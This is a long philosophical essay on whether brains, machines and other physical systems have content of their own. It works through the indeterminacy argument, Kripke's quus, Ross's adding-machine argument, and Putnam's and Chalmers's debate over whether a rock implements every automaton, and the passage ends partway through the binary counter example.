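# Whether physical and computational systems have representational content of their own: the indeterminacy argument in ten cases

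## What it would take for a state to represent something in its own right

Representation is the relation between a thing and what it stands for. A road map stands for the roads of a region, a sentence for a state of affairs, and a belief for the way its owner takes things to be. Philosophers call this feature intentionality, or aboutness, though the word has no special link to intentions. Scientists routinely describe the inner states of physical systems such as brains and computers as standing for things too. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a state can do this in its own right or only because somebody reads it that way.

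The modern debate starts with a passage that the philosopher Franz Brentano published in 1874. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, it contains three theses. The first is that mental states are directed at things other than themselves. The second is that the objects of these states have what Brentano called "intentional inexistence", a phrase whose meaning scholars still dispute, though part of the point is that one can think about what does not exist. The third is that all mental states have this directedness and nothing else does. "No physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it," Brentano wrote. Anyone who thinks that minds are physical has to reject that sentence and explain how a physical thing can be about something. Fred Dretske compared this task to baking "a mental cake using only physical yeast and flour", and spent much of his career on it.

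### Vehicle, content and error

A representation has a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the physical state or pattern that carries the content. The content is what that state is about, and it sets a condition that the world may or may not meet. For example, a driver looks at a map that shows a bridge over the next river and comes to believe that there is a bridge ahead. The map's vehicle is ink on paper, and the belief's vehicle is presumably some state of her brain. Both have the same content, that a bridge crosses the river, although ink and neurons have almost nothing in common.

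If a flood washed the bridge away last night, the map and the driver's belief are both wrong this morning, even though neither the ink nor the driver's brain has changed. These are cases of misrepresentation, in which a state has a content that does not fit how things are.

The oak's rings, by contrast, carry information about its age but cannot misrepresent it. They carry this information because a year's growth normally lays down one ring. If an odd summer produced two, a forester who counted them would get the age wrong, but the mistake would be the forester's. Paul Grice called this kind of meaning natural meaning. Smoke naturally means fire, whereas someone can say the word "fire" when nothing is burning. Many philosophers conclude that a state that cannot misrepresent does not represent at all, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*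 (2004). John Searle goes further. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his *Consciousness and Language* interprets him, he holds that the rings contain information only if a thinker is able to read it off. Most other writers on the subject use "information" for a plain correlation, which would exist even if nobody ever visited the forest.

Whether a state represents anything is a separate question from why, if it does, it represents one thing rather than another. The rings raise the first question, while the indeterminacy argument is mainly about the second. But if no content is ever a better candidate than the alternatives, the state starts to look like one with no content.

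### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

The map has derived content, meaning that it represents roads only because a cartographer drew it and drivers use it. John Haugeland, Searle and Jerry Fodor say that sentences have derived content too. It seems that not all content can be derived. The driver can give the map content only because her own thoughts are about roads, and if those thoughts also needed an interpreter, the interpreter's thoughts would need another. Original content, which a state has without anyone assigning it, would stop the regress. Daniel Dennett, the best-known dissenter, rejects any sharp line between original and derived content on the ground that our own original content is itself a product of natural selection.

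Writers often call original content "intrinsic" and then slip into using the word for a much stronger claim, that a system's present internal make-up alone settles the content. Content settled that way would be internally fixed. Original content need not be internally fixed, as a comparison with being a grandmother shows. Nobody assigns a woman that status, so in one good sense she has it in her own right. But examining her body alone would not reveal it, and an exact physical copy of her with no descendants would not be a grandmother.

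Causal and functional accounts claim that content is original but deny that it is internally fixed. In this respect they treat it like being a grandmother, which depends on a person's relations to others. Defenders of functional accounts mostly accept that two beings could be physical replicas "from the skin in" and still differ in what their thoughts refer to. This reflects a more general position, externalism, which *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes as a denial that internal features fully ground a person's capacity to represent. The person's surroundings and society also help ground it.

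Some philosophers and scientists argue that content can be fixed internally, and the idea has some plausibility. A brain in a vat, fed the same stimulation as a brain in a body, would seem to have matching beliefs about beaches and drinks, though the beliefs would be false. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) starts from a similar intuition, contrasting bit strings with brain states. Software can open the same bit string as a picture or as a sound file, and nothing in the bits favours either, whereas a brain state of seeing a red square could not equally be one of seeing a green triangle. Lässig measures ambiguity as H(I|R), the uncertainty about the interpretation I given the representation R, which is zero when only one interpretation is possible.

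The experiment used small networks that sort images of handwritten digits, with ten output neurons, one per digit. Lässig shuffled these neurons and kept only the table of similarities between their incoming connections. He then tried all 3,628,800 orderings to find the one that best matched a reference table, averaged from five networks whose digit labels he knew. For networks trained with dropout, a method that switches off some neurons at random during training, the best match assigned every neuron to the correct digit. It assigned 38% of neurons correctly for networks with standard training and 12% for untrained networks, near the chance level of 10%.

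So internal relations can be distinctive enough to tell a network's nodes apart, unlike those in the bit string. It doesn't follow that these relations make the nodes *about* digits. The labels came from the reference networks, which had them because people had paired images with digits. Lässig concedes that his measure is really H(I|R,C), where C is a context that includes the type of network, the data and what one is trying to decode. He replies that the context can also be recovered from the structure, since a classifier told digit networks from clothing networks with 99.8% accuracy when both had dropout. But the classifier only had to choose between two known options. A domain that nobody thought of, with the same pattern of similarities, would fit the table equally well.

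### Four accounts of what content depends on

On the similarity account, a state represents what it resembles, as a portrait resembles its sitter. A thought about a sheep would then have to share some feature with the sheep, and it is not obvious what that could be. On the causal account, a state represents what causes it, or what it carries information about. The thought is about sheep because encounters with sheep cause it.

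According to the functional account, or teleosemantics, a state represents whatever selection, training or design gave it the job of indicating or of guiding behaviour towards. A state can fail to do its job, just as a damaged heart can fail to pump, so on this account the sheep-thought can be an error when a goat sets it off on the foggy evening. According to the structural account, a set of states represents a domain by preserving its pattern of relations. For example, the distances between dots on a road map correspond to the distances between towns, though the dots need not look like towns.

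These accounts can be combined. Ruth Millikan's version of teleosemantics, for example, includes a structural condition on how a family of signals must map onto the world for the systems that use them to do their jobs in the usual way.

### The indeterminacy argument

Critics make some version of the following argument against each account. F stands for the kind of fact that the account says fixes content, described without words like "means" or "refers".

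1. The state has one content rather than any of its rivals.
2. The facts of kind F fit the rivals equally well.
3. Facts that fit several rival contents equally well do not settle which of them the state has.
4. So facts of kind F do not fix the state's content.

W. V. Quine supplied the standard example. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, so whatever causes a thought about one is also present to cause a thought about the other. If F covers only such causes, it gives no reason to interpret the thought as being about rabbits rather than undetached rabbit parts.

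What the indeterminacy argument shows depends on how much F includes. If F includes only a system's present internal state, the argument shows that content is not internally fixed, which causal and functional theorists already believe. If F also includes causes, the argument threatens causal accounts, and if it includes the history of selection, the argument threatens functional ones. The conclusion bears on whether a physical thing can have original content at all only if F includes every physical fact. It is easy to prove only the first of these conclusions and then claim the last.

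Bergman's *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (2024) defines indeterminacy precisely. A theory of content supplies, for each possible content P, a condition that a state must meet to have that content. The theory is indeterminate if some state meets the conditions for two or more contents. His toy example is a theory on which a thought has the content P if and only if the fact that P helped to cause the thought. Bergman is at his parents' house for Christmas and thinks that his mother is tall. Her being 180 cm tall helped to cause the thought, and so did his being there for Christmas, so the toy theory gives the thought both contents. It does not give the thought the content that Neil Armstrong was first on the moon, because that fact presumably played no part in causing it. Showing that a state has two candidate contents therefore does not show that it could have any content whatsoever.

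An assignment maps vehicles to the things they are taken to stand for. Indeterminacy differs from underdetermination, in which an observer's evidence does not show which assignment is right, although there may be a right one. No one can read Linear A, the script of Minoan Crete, and several decipherments might fit the surviving tablets, but it would be rash to infer that the scribes meant nothing in particular. What interpreters cannot find out therefore does not show that a system lacks original content. The indeterminacy argument has to show that rival assignments are consistent with *all* the facts allowed to fix content, including those that no one will ever discover.

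Some popular statements of the indeterminacy argument don't establish that the physical facts leave content open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) gives the example of a Martian who knows every physical fact about Earth and still cannot tell whether we think about rabbits or about undetached rabbit parts. That may be because the facts leave content open, or equally because the Martian lacks the right theory of how such facts fix content, much as a person could know a great deal about the stuff in lakes without having worked out what makes it water.

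A symmetry is better evidence. Lässig also ran his matching test with only two of the output neurons, and it did no better than chance. It could not have done better, because the table contained only the similarity between the two neurons, which stays the same when they are swapped. Both assignments of digits fit that similarity equally well, so no observer could use it alone to choose between them. A different kind of fact, such as which neuron responds to images of a 3, may break the tie. A good indeterminacy argument shows that a given set of facts has a symmetry like this one, and people usually answer it by adding a fact of another kind.

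Colin McGinn raises a different worry in *Difficulties with Indeterminacy*. Saying that the facts do not determine whether a word means rabbits or rabbit parts presupposes two distinct contents. McGinn concludes that the argument concerns the link between words and meanings, and that nothing drastic follows about the nature of meanings themselves. This seems right, but a physical state would still lack determinate content if it had no definite link to any one of several definite contents.

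### Ways to respond

The most common response is to add further facts to F until they single out one candidate. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names the two usual additions, the information a state carries and the use the system makes of it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) adds history, arguing that present causal relations do not supply a standard by which a state could be incorrect. The added facts must not themselves involve content. If a state's function depends on what a designer intended, the account gives the state only derived content.

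Bergman would rather give up step 1, at least for some states. He asks whether a theory that assigns several candidate contents to a state can still allow for error and make sense of behaviour, which are among the things we want from content. It can allow for some error, since a state with two candidates is plainly in error when the world satisfies neither. It is harder to say how much indeterminacy is tolerable in a human belief, as opposed to a frog's visual signal.

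Others hold that an interpreter settles which content a state has. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) attributes to Frances Egan the view that content is something a theorist posits in explaining a system, and Dennett treats talk of beliefs as a stance that is useful for prediction. Critics ask why the stance should predict so well if it describes nothing real. There is also a regress, because the interpreter's own thoughts would need another interpreter to settle their content.

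A growing number of philosophers ground content in consciousness. They hold that thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about undetached rabbit parts, and that this difference fixes which of the two someone is thinking about. Whether abstract thoughts have such distinctive feels is controversial. Arguing for the view from indeterminacy also leads to dualism, because if the physical facts leave content indeterminate and experience makes it determinate, then experience is something over and above the physical facts. Adam Pautz, who is sympathetic to grounding content in consciousness, objects to the argument partly for this reason.

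Johns (2013), in *Why physicalism seems to be (and is) incompatible with intentionality*, welcomes such a conclusion. He traces the intuition that no machine could be a mind to the fact that physical states have precise mathematical descriptions and are completely intelligible. He argues that this intuition is correct. On this view, thought is not wholly physical.

The remaining option is to deny that there is any content to determine. Quine thought we could either accept that talk of meaning and belief is indispensable, along with a science of it that physics cannot absorb, or keep physicalism and treat such talk as baseless. Eliminative materialists such as Paul Churchland choose the second and deny that beliefs and desires exist. They then have to explain road maps without appealing to desires, though these physical objects seem to exist only because somebody wanted to show where the roads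 go.

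## An adding machine: addition, or a function that differs for large numbers

When someone enters 2 and 3 into an adding machine and it shows 5, most people would say that it has added two numbers. But addition is defined for infinitely many pairs of numbers, and any machine will handle only finitely many of them in its lifetime. Many other functions give the same answers as addition for all of those pairs and different answers for others. If the machine computes addition and none of these other functions, something about the machine or its surroundings must make that so.

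Saul Kripke raised this problem about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which develops a sceptical argument that he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. A woman has only ever added numbers below 57, and someone now asks her for 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic objects that, if she wants to go on using "+" as she always has, she should answer 5, because she has always meant by it a function called "quus":

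- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

The sceptic agrees that 68 + 57 = 125. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, he doubts whether the speaker's "+" ever stood for addition. Her past answers were all correct sums, but quus, a function that differs from addition only for large numbers, would have given the same answers. He admits that the hypothesis that she meant quus is wild and no doubt false, and asks only which fact about her makes it false. Kripke considers at least ten candidates in his book, and the sceptic has an answer to each.

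### Past outputs and dispositions

A shopkeeper owns a mechanical adding machine with eight columns of keys and a row of nine numbered wheels. Whenever a wheel passes 9, a tooth pushes the next wheel forward by one. The shopkeeper has never entered a number above 56.

The machine's past outputs fit quus as well as they fit plus, but we can also consider what it would do with new inputs. If the shopkeeper entered 68 and 57 tomorrow, the wheels would turn to 125, because no part of the gears changes the result when a number reaches 57. *More on the Ross/Feser argument* (2013), a blog post about a later version of the puzzle, argues that people who find the machine's function indeterminate are treating the machine as a black box. This objection seems right against quus itself. The machine's disposition to show 125 is as physical as a glass's disposition to shatter, and the machine has it even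 if nobody ever presses those keys.

The machine has eight columns of keys, so nobody can enter 100,000,000 or more. The sceptic can therefore choose a function that gives the sum when both numbers are below 100,000,000 and gives 5 otherwise. The machine has no disposition to give either answer for larger numbers. Kripke makes the same argument about people. He defines a function, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "skaddition", that gives the sum for any numbers small enough for us to have a disposition to add them, and 5 for the rest. A person's dispositions are finite, so all of them together fit skaddition as well as addition.

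Kripke rejects the natural reply that she *would* give the sum of larger numbers if she had a bigger brain and a longer life. He says nobody has any idea what a person with enough extra brain matter would say, and that she might go mad. Stipulating that she would carry out her intention to add doesn't help, because the question was what makes it an intention to add.

The adding machine does a little better here, since we know what a ninth column of keys would do if someone built it like the other eight. But someone could also build a ninth column that set the display to 5, and it is hard to see what in the present machine makes the first extension the right one. Some machines fit neither function. If a machine has eight columns of keys and only eight wheels, adding 1 to 99,999,999 returns every wheel to 0, because there is no ninth wheel to carry to. Strictly speaking, such a machine gives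 only the last eight digits of the sum, which is a function in its own right. We call it an adding machine with a limitation, but its gears would turn in the same way if someone had wanted only those eight digits.

Breakdowns are a bigger problem than finitude for the view that a machine's dispositions determine which function it computes, because they affect numbers that people use. Suppose the tooth on the units wheel wears down and no longer pushes the tens wheel. Given 68 and 57, the machine now produces 115 instead of 125. If a machine computes whatever function it is disposed to produce, this one is working properly and computing a function slightly different from addition. But we want to say that it is a broken adding machine.

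*Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (Feser 2013) gives much weight to Kripke's discussion of machines. Whether an output is a malfunction depends on which program the machine is running, and that is what we were trying to determine. The same difficulty arises for people. Suppose someone is disposed to answer 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and so on. On a theory that derives her meaning from her dispositions, we cannot say that she means plus and is making mistakes. Kripke's general objection is that dispositions concern what she will say, whereas what she means by "+" should determine what she ought to say.

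### Designers, simplicity and natural properties

In practice, people settle the matter by asking what the machine is for. Its designer wanted it to add, so 115 is a fault. This answer is reasonable, but it gives the machine only derived content. It also raises Kripke's original question again, since the designer's word "add" must itself mean addition. Suppose she explains that adding means putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them. The sceptic will ask whether by "count" she meant counting or "quounting", which agrees with counting for every heap she has met so far. She can't answer by citing another rule, because that rule would need interpreting too.

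Addition is also simpler than quus. Kripke replies, in effect, that simplicity may help us choose between hypotheses that both fit the evidence, but it doesn't resolve indeterminacy, because the sceptic claims that nothing makes either hypothesis true.

That reply doesn't work against someone who thinks simplicity, or something like it, is part of what fixes content. David Lewis took this view in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). He held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that share them really are alike. Green things are alike in a way that "grue" things are not, where, in Nelson Goodman's example, a thing is grue if it is green before some date or blue after it. According to Lewis, natural properties are more eligible to be what a thought is about, whether or not the thinker has considered the matter. Cases of adding are all alike in a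 way that cases of quadding are not, so on this view someone whose use fits both means addition.

If the same principle holds for machines, it excludes the function that jumps to 5 for large numbers, and it gives some reason to count the worn machine as a broken adder. But Lewis needs both an objective ranking of properties and a principle that content follows this ranking where use doesn't settle it, and critics ask why content should follow it. Naturalness also doesn't rule out every rival to addition. The function that drops everything beyond the eighth digit is fairly natural, and it fits a machine with eight wheels better than addition does.

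### Ross's argument

James Ross, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, thought that the adding machine revealed something about people. In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992) he gave an argument that later writers summarise as follows:

1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

Formal thinking includes adding, squaring, and reasoning by modus ponens, the step from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". Ross calls a process determinate if it has one definite form and no other form incompatible with it. This sense of "determinate" is unrelated to determinism in physics.

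In support of the first premise, Ross considers someone who adds 11 and 11. If she is really adding, what she does would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22, and the right sum for any other pair. This is true of each sum she works out, however few there are. Adding is more than producing the right list of answers, since a device could produce the same list by fetching each answer from a sealed envelope. The point is clearer in logic, where modus ponens never leads from truth to falsehood, whatever "p" and "q" are. If someone's reasoning were no more a case of modus ponens than of some form that sometimes leads from truth to falsehood, it would not be valid.

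Ross also argues that denying the first premise has unacceptable consequences, and Feser, who defends him, describes four. First, the denial implies that nobody has ever added, which is very hard to believe. Second, it conflicts with the existence of mathematics and logic, on which the natural sciences depend. Third, if nobody ever reasons in a valid form, then neither does the person who argues against Ross. Fourth, anyone who says that people never really add must have a definite thought of what adding is, which is the kind of thought she denies.

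To support the second premise, Ross adapts quus so that it differs from addition only after the machine's lifetime. One such function gives the sum until a date 10<sup>40</sup> years away and the sum plus one from then on. Running the machine for ever would not settle which function it computes, because two functions can agree on all even numbers and differ on odd ones. A physical process is like a finite set of points, through which one can draw many curves. Addition also can't simply be the turning of gears, because then no electronic calculator could add. If it is instead a more abstract pattern that gears and circuits share, the physical states would have to determine that pattern rather than its rivals, and Ross thinks that they can't.

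Ross concludes that the machine does not add at all, which is a stronger claim than that it is indeterminate which function the machine computes. He argues that nothing can realise a function unless it excludes the incompatible ones, so a machine that excludes none of them realises none of them. "The machine adds the way puppets walk," he writes, and we use the word "adds" for both the machine and ourselves because the machine reliably gets our results.

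The argument as a whole may seem fallacious, because a thought about a perfectly definite function need not be perfectly definite, just as a thought about a red sports car is not red. Robert Pasnau made this kind of objection to Thomas Aquinas. Feser answers that Ross attributes determinacy to the thinking as well as to its object, which makes the argument valid. But it also means that the precision of addition does not support the first premise. Kripke insists that addition is completely precise, yet his sceptic still denies that anything makes it what we mean by "plus".

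### From what we cannot know to what is not so

The physicist Robert Oerter objects in *Against Physicalism* (2013) that Ross has shown only underdetermination. Many curves pass through a finite set of points, but one of those curves may still have produced the points. Ross claims that the indeterminacy exists physically and logically, "not just epistemically", but Oerter thinks the argument doesn't establish this.

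Oerter is right about the examples that Ross relies on most. A function that changes at a distant date is consistent with everything the machine has done, but not with how it works. Nothing in the gears keeps track of the date, and if they lasted that long, the machine would still give sums. This is true of the machine now, whether or not anyone has looked inside.

Feser's version of the argument is harder to answer in this way. If we know every physical fact about the machine with the worn tooth, we can predict that it will show 115, but we may still not be able to say whether 115 is a wrong answer to an addition or a right answer to something else. Feser thinks we can find out only by asking the person who programmed or designed the machine, and concludes that its physical properties don't determine which it is. The physical facts determine what the machine will do, but apparently not what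 it ought to do. The argument for the second premise should rest on this point about malfunction, and distant dates add little to it.

Peter Dillard had made the charge about knowledge earlier, in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011), which criticizes Ross's argument and a separate one by Peter Geach about the timing of thoughts. Feser reports some of Dillard's other objections. One is that an AND gate differs determinately from an OR gate, and Feser gives the same answer about malfunction and the designer. Another is that a match is disposed to produce flame in particular, and that Ross, as an Aristotelian, accepts such natural tendencies. Feser replies that material things only approximate the pure forms that an intellect abstracts from them.

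In a second paper Dillard invents "schmitosis", which is like mitosis, the division of a cell into two with the same chromosomes, except that after some enormous number of divisions the new cells get entirely different chromosomes. Every division so far fits both descriptions. Nobody concludes from this that there is no fact about whether cells undergo mitosis, or that mitosis is immaterial. Dillard suggests that mitosis is physical even if we cannot derive it from lower-level physical facts, and that the same might be true of thinking.

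Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, replies that the cases are not parallel, because mitosis has no meaning. This reply is awkward for a defender of Ross, because Ross's second premise covers every physical process, and Ross himself says that a falling body satisfies some incompatible function just as well as the law of falling bodies. Ross could instead say that mitosis, like a benzene ring, is a structure in a particular kind of matter and so not a pure function. But the arrangement of gears in an adding machine is also a structure in matter, and as definite as a benzene ring. Moreover, biologists say that a cell division has gone wrong without supposing that anyone designed the cell. If they are entitled to say so, then some standards of malfunction don't come from designers, and a defender of the second premise has to show that no such standard could apply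 to a brain.

Brian Leftow raises a similar objection. He suggests that the brain together with its physical environment may settle content even if the brain alone does not. Feser replies that we can treat the brain and its environment, or even the whole universe, as one large machine and ask again whether its next output is a malfunction. This answers the objection only if no physical fact, including facts about history, supplies a standard for malfunction. Functional accounts say that a history of selection supplies one. Feser needs these accounts to be wrong, but the adding machine can't show that they are, because it has no such history apart from its designers and users.

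### Whether people are any more determinate

Oerter also complained that Ross applied his reasoning selectively. If the argument from outputs shows that a machine can't add, it should show the same of Hilda, a human being who can. Feser answers that it would show this only if Hilda were purely physical, which is the point in dispute. Both sides agree that the machine is physical, so Feser concludes that it doesn't add. He also concludes that Hilda is not purely physical, because she does add. Ross is therefore consistent. But Hilda, like the machine, gives only finitely many answers and would break down over large enough numbers, so the whole difference between them comes from the first premise and not from anything an observer could record.

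Kripke does not accept that difference. His sceptic considers physical facts and also mental ones, such as images, feelings and anything she may have said to herself, and finds that quus fits them all. Even if she once thought "I mean plus and not quus", the sceptic can ask what she meant by that. In what Kripke calls the sceptical solution, Wittgenstein concedes that no fact about her makes it true that she means plus. We may still say that she means it if her answers agree with ours often enough, because this is how a community uses such remarks. Ross thinks Kripke had what he needed to reach a better conclusion, which is that if physical facts leave open what we are doing, and we are definitely adding, then we are more than physical.

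So Ross needs a mental state that the sceptic cannot reinterpret. Kripke considers the idea that meaning addition by "plus" is a primitive state, which consists in nothing else, and calls it desperate. It would have to be a finite state in a finite mind that somehow settles the answer to every possible sum. Feser defends the idea with a distinction from scholastic philosophy. A written word is a mark that also has a meaning, so we can imagine the same mark with a different meaning. He says a concept has no nature apart from being about what it is about, so the sceptic has nothing to reinterpret. He therefore separates concepts from mental images. We can't picture the difference between a figure with 1,000 sides and one with 1,002, but we understand it.

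This describes what would stop the sceptic but doesn't explain how anything could be like that. Philosophers who appeal to consciousness at this point need to give a similar explanation. Feser accepts that some mystery may remain but says it is better than incoherence. His case then depends on whether denying that thought is determinate really is incoherent.

Feser says that Bernard Williams, Daniel Dennett and others more or less deny it. One of Oerter's readers put a mild version of the view in a comment, saying that brains don't strictly add but come close enough. Ross would say that close enough won't do for logic, because a form of reasoning that only nearly always preserves truth is not valid. Dillard replies in his second paper that whether one sentence follows from another doesn't depend on facts about human thinking. Feser grants that it might not, but says that we would then have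 no way of making our own thoughts follow the valid forms. Following them may not require determinacy in Ross's sense, however. If a person's reasoning agrees with modus ponens for every sentence she could think, it will never lead her from truths to a falsehood, even if nothing settles what she would do with a sentence too long for her to think. This assumes that her sentences have contents that can be true or false, which Kripke's sceptic would also question.

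Dillard also borrows from W. V. Quine the idea that we can count someone as adding so long as her answers don't provoke "bizarreness reactions" such as blank stares. Feser shows that this fails as a test of valid reasoning. Many beginners will stare blankly at a valid argument such as "Either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue; 2 + 2 is not 5; so the sky is blue", and they may well nod at an invalid one such as "If it is raining, the streets are wet; the streets are wet; so it is raining". Feser also points out that a stare needs interpreting as much as a word does.

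The remaining objection is that one has to think determinately of addition to deny that anyone does. Kripke's sceptic anticipates this, so he starts by questioning only what a speaker meant in the past. He lets everyone assume at first that their present words are in order, intending to refute this later. He argues that nothing could have fixed the past meaning, and only then extends the result to the present. Someone who accepts his conclusion can't claim to have stated it in perfectly determinate terms. That is embarrassing, but it doesn't prove that our thoughts settle the answer for numbers nobody could ever think of. The person who accepts the conclusion may reply that she thinks of addition as definitely as anyone does. Our thoughts may be definite enough to rule out a function that departs from addition at 57 without having the unlimited determinacy that Ross requires. Someone can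 therefore be sure that she can add and still reasonably doubt the first premise.

Suppose the second premise is true and the first is false. Ross would still be right that the physical facts about the shopkeeper's machine don't make it compute addition in particular. But this would no longer distinguish the machine from the shopkeeper, who might add only in the sense that his answers agree with everyone else's. The machine may add in that sense too. The indeterminacy would be fairly narrow. Once we read the wheels as digits in the usual way, a working machine is not multiplying or subtracting, and the remaining candidates agree with addition for nearly every number the shopkeeper can enter. The adding machine doesn't support Hilary Putnam's far stronger claim that a rock runs every program.

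## A rock and a wall: whether every object runs every program

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a table of which state follows which. If the proof works, the shopkeeper's adding machine computes far more than addition and similar functions, and so does the counter it stands on.

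Putnam argued against the view that to have a mind is to implement the right computation. If a rock implements every automaton, it implements that one too, and so would have a mind. Putnam concluded that computation can't be what makes something a mind. The proof also threatens any attempt to explain content by what a system computes, because if the proof is sound, a brain or a laptop computes nothing that a rock doesn't.

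### Putnam's construction

Putnam's example is an automaton with two states, A and B, each of which leads to the other. An object can implement it only if the object's physical states can be mapped to A and B so that each state causes the next in the right order. David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's argument in detail before criticizing it. Suppose a rock lies on a hillside from 12:00 to 12:07.

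1. Divide the period into seven one-minute intervals.
2. Consider the rock's total physical state, down to the last particle. Putnam argues that this state never repeats, because radiation and gravity from changing surroundings keep reaching the rock.
3. Group together all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, and call the group s1. Do the same for the other minutes, up to s7. Since no total state repeats, the groups don't overlap.
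4. Define a new physical state, a, as being in s1 or s3 or s5 or s7. Define another, b, as being in s2 or s4 or s6.
5. Map a to A and b to B. The rock now goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.
6. Someone who knew the laws of nature and everything that acted on the rock could work out, from its being in a during one minute, that it would be in b during the next. So, Putnam says, being in a causes it to go into b.

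The same seven minutes will fit any other automaton of this kind, such as one that cycles through A, B and C.

| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock's state | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Two-state automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Three-state automaton | A | B | C | A | B | C | A |

Step 4 looks like cheating, since s1 and s3 may have nothing in common that s2 lacks. David Lewis's principle about natural properties would exclude a state like a. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection, because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule out a. He also defends Putnam against the charge that a and b change with time. Putnam uses the clock only to pick out the total states. If the rock entered one of the s1 states at another time,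 it would be in a then too.

### Searle's wall

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), John Searle makes a similar claim about the wall behind him. He says that some pattern in the movements of its enormous number of molecules has the same structure as WordStar, an early word-processing program. A big enough wall would then be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

Searle reaches this conclusion by asking what makes something a computer. Writers on computing often point out that you could build one from cogs, water pipes, or pigeons trained to peck in the right order. Nobody says this about carburettors, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect. A computer only needs states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s, and Searle thinks everything has those.

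Searle cares less about the wall example than about the principle behind it, that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". By syntax he means symbols and the rules for manipulating them, apart from what the symbols mean. His better-known Chinese Room argument, about a man who follows rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding them, was meant to show that syntax isn't enough for meaning. Here he argues that a physical system doesn't even have syntax until an observer assigns it.

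Searle admits that we could probably define computation tightly enough that the wall wouldn't count as running every program. He mentions proposals that require causal relations among a program's states, or that people be able to program and control the device. But he thinks a state would still be computational only relative to somebody's assignment. Whether he is right depends on what the tighter definition requires.

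### Transitions that never happened

Chalmers thinks Putnam's rock fails to implement the two-state automaton because the rock doesn't go from a to b reliably. Suppose a walker had kicked the rock into a stream at 12:03. The rock was in a just before, so it should have gone into b. But its total state in the stream would have been one that never occurred on the actual afternoon, and such states belong to neither a nor b. The all-knowing calculator in step 6 can predict b only by using information about what acts on the rock *during* the next minute, including the absence of walkers. Chalmers says this is not allowed, because the present state has to fix the next one by itself.

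An automaton's table may also contain states that a particular run never reaches. Suppose A and B lead to each other, as before, and so do two further states, C and D. A device that implements this table would go into D if somebody put it into C. Putnam's construction doesn't associate C with any state of the rock, because it reproduces only a trace, the list of states that an automaton goes through on one run.

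Chalmers therefore requires that the right transitions would also occur in circumstances that did not arise. Putnam had objected that such claims rest on vague comparisons between possible worlds. Chalmers answers that his requirement involves no comparison, because it covers all, or perhaps most, situations in which the rock is in state a, including those that never arise, just as the law of gravity covers every pair of masses.

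Mark Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, gives up Putnam's full conclusion and defends a weaker one, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. This would still be a problem for anyone who thinks that experience depends only on what actually happens in a system. Tim Maudlin had raised a related worry in 1989. If we block a connection in a currently idle part of the system, some claims about what the system would have done become false, and it seems odd that this could change its experience.

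But it is odd only as a claim about experience. A calculator with a disconnected 7 key can't multiply by 7, even on a day when nobody presses the key. When we ask what a system computes, it seems right to count what it would have done.

This requirement doesn't get rid of Putnam's result, as Chalmers himself shows. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it. Radioactive decay might provide one. Suppose it also contains what Chalmers calls a dial, a part that stays in whatever state someone puts it in. A scratch on the surface will do, since it could have been in a different place. Chalmers proves that every object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no inputs, provided the clock doesn't run out of states.

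The automaton with four states illustrates the proof. If the scratch is in its actual place, we count the odd ticks of the clock as A and the even ticks as B. If it is an inch to the left, we count the odd ticks as C and the even ticks as D. Under this mapping, the rock goes from A to B even if someone kicks it, and it would have gone from C to D with the scratch in the other position.

Putnam was nearly right about the automaton that alternates between A and B, and an ordinary rock may well implement it. Chalmers responds that this automaton is too simple to matter. An automaton without inputs can only go through a fixed sequence of states until it enters a loop.

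Automata with inputs can branch. Putnam claimed that anything with the right outward behaviour implements *every* such automaton with that behaviour. For example, one automaton outputs 0 whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. On Putnam's argument, a device built to implement the first also implements the second. He never claimed that a rock implements every automaton with inputs.

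Chalmers again finds that the device would not have made the right transitions if its inputs had been different, and again finds a way around this. If the device also has a dial and records every input it receives, there is a mapping on which it does test for primes. So two people who behave alike would implement the same automata if each carried a video camera and a dial in a pocket. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive but thinks we must accept it as long as we describe a system as being in one undivided state at a time.

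### Parts that vary independently

The states of real computers and brains have parts, and what one part does next depends on the others. Chalmers builds this into his combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of values, one for each part. To implement it, a physical system must have a separate region for each item on the list. It must also be true that the system would make the right transition from every combination of values, including combinations that never come up.

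A two-digit binary counter shows how much difference it makes to take a system's parts into account. The counter goes through 00, 01, 10 and 11 and then returns to 00. The right digit changes at every step, and the left digit changes only if the right digit was 1. If we ignore the separate digits, the counter is just a loop of four states, and a rock with a clock in it implements the same loop.

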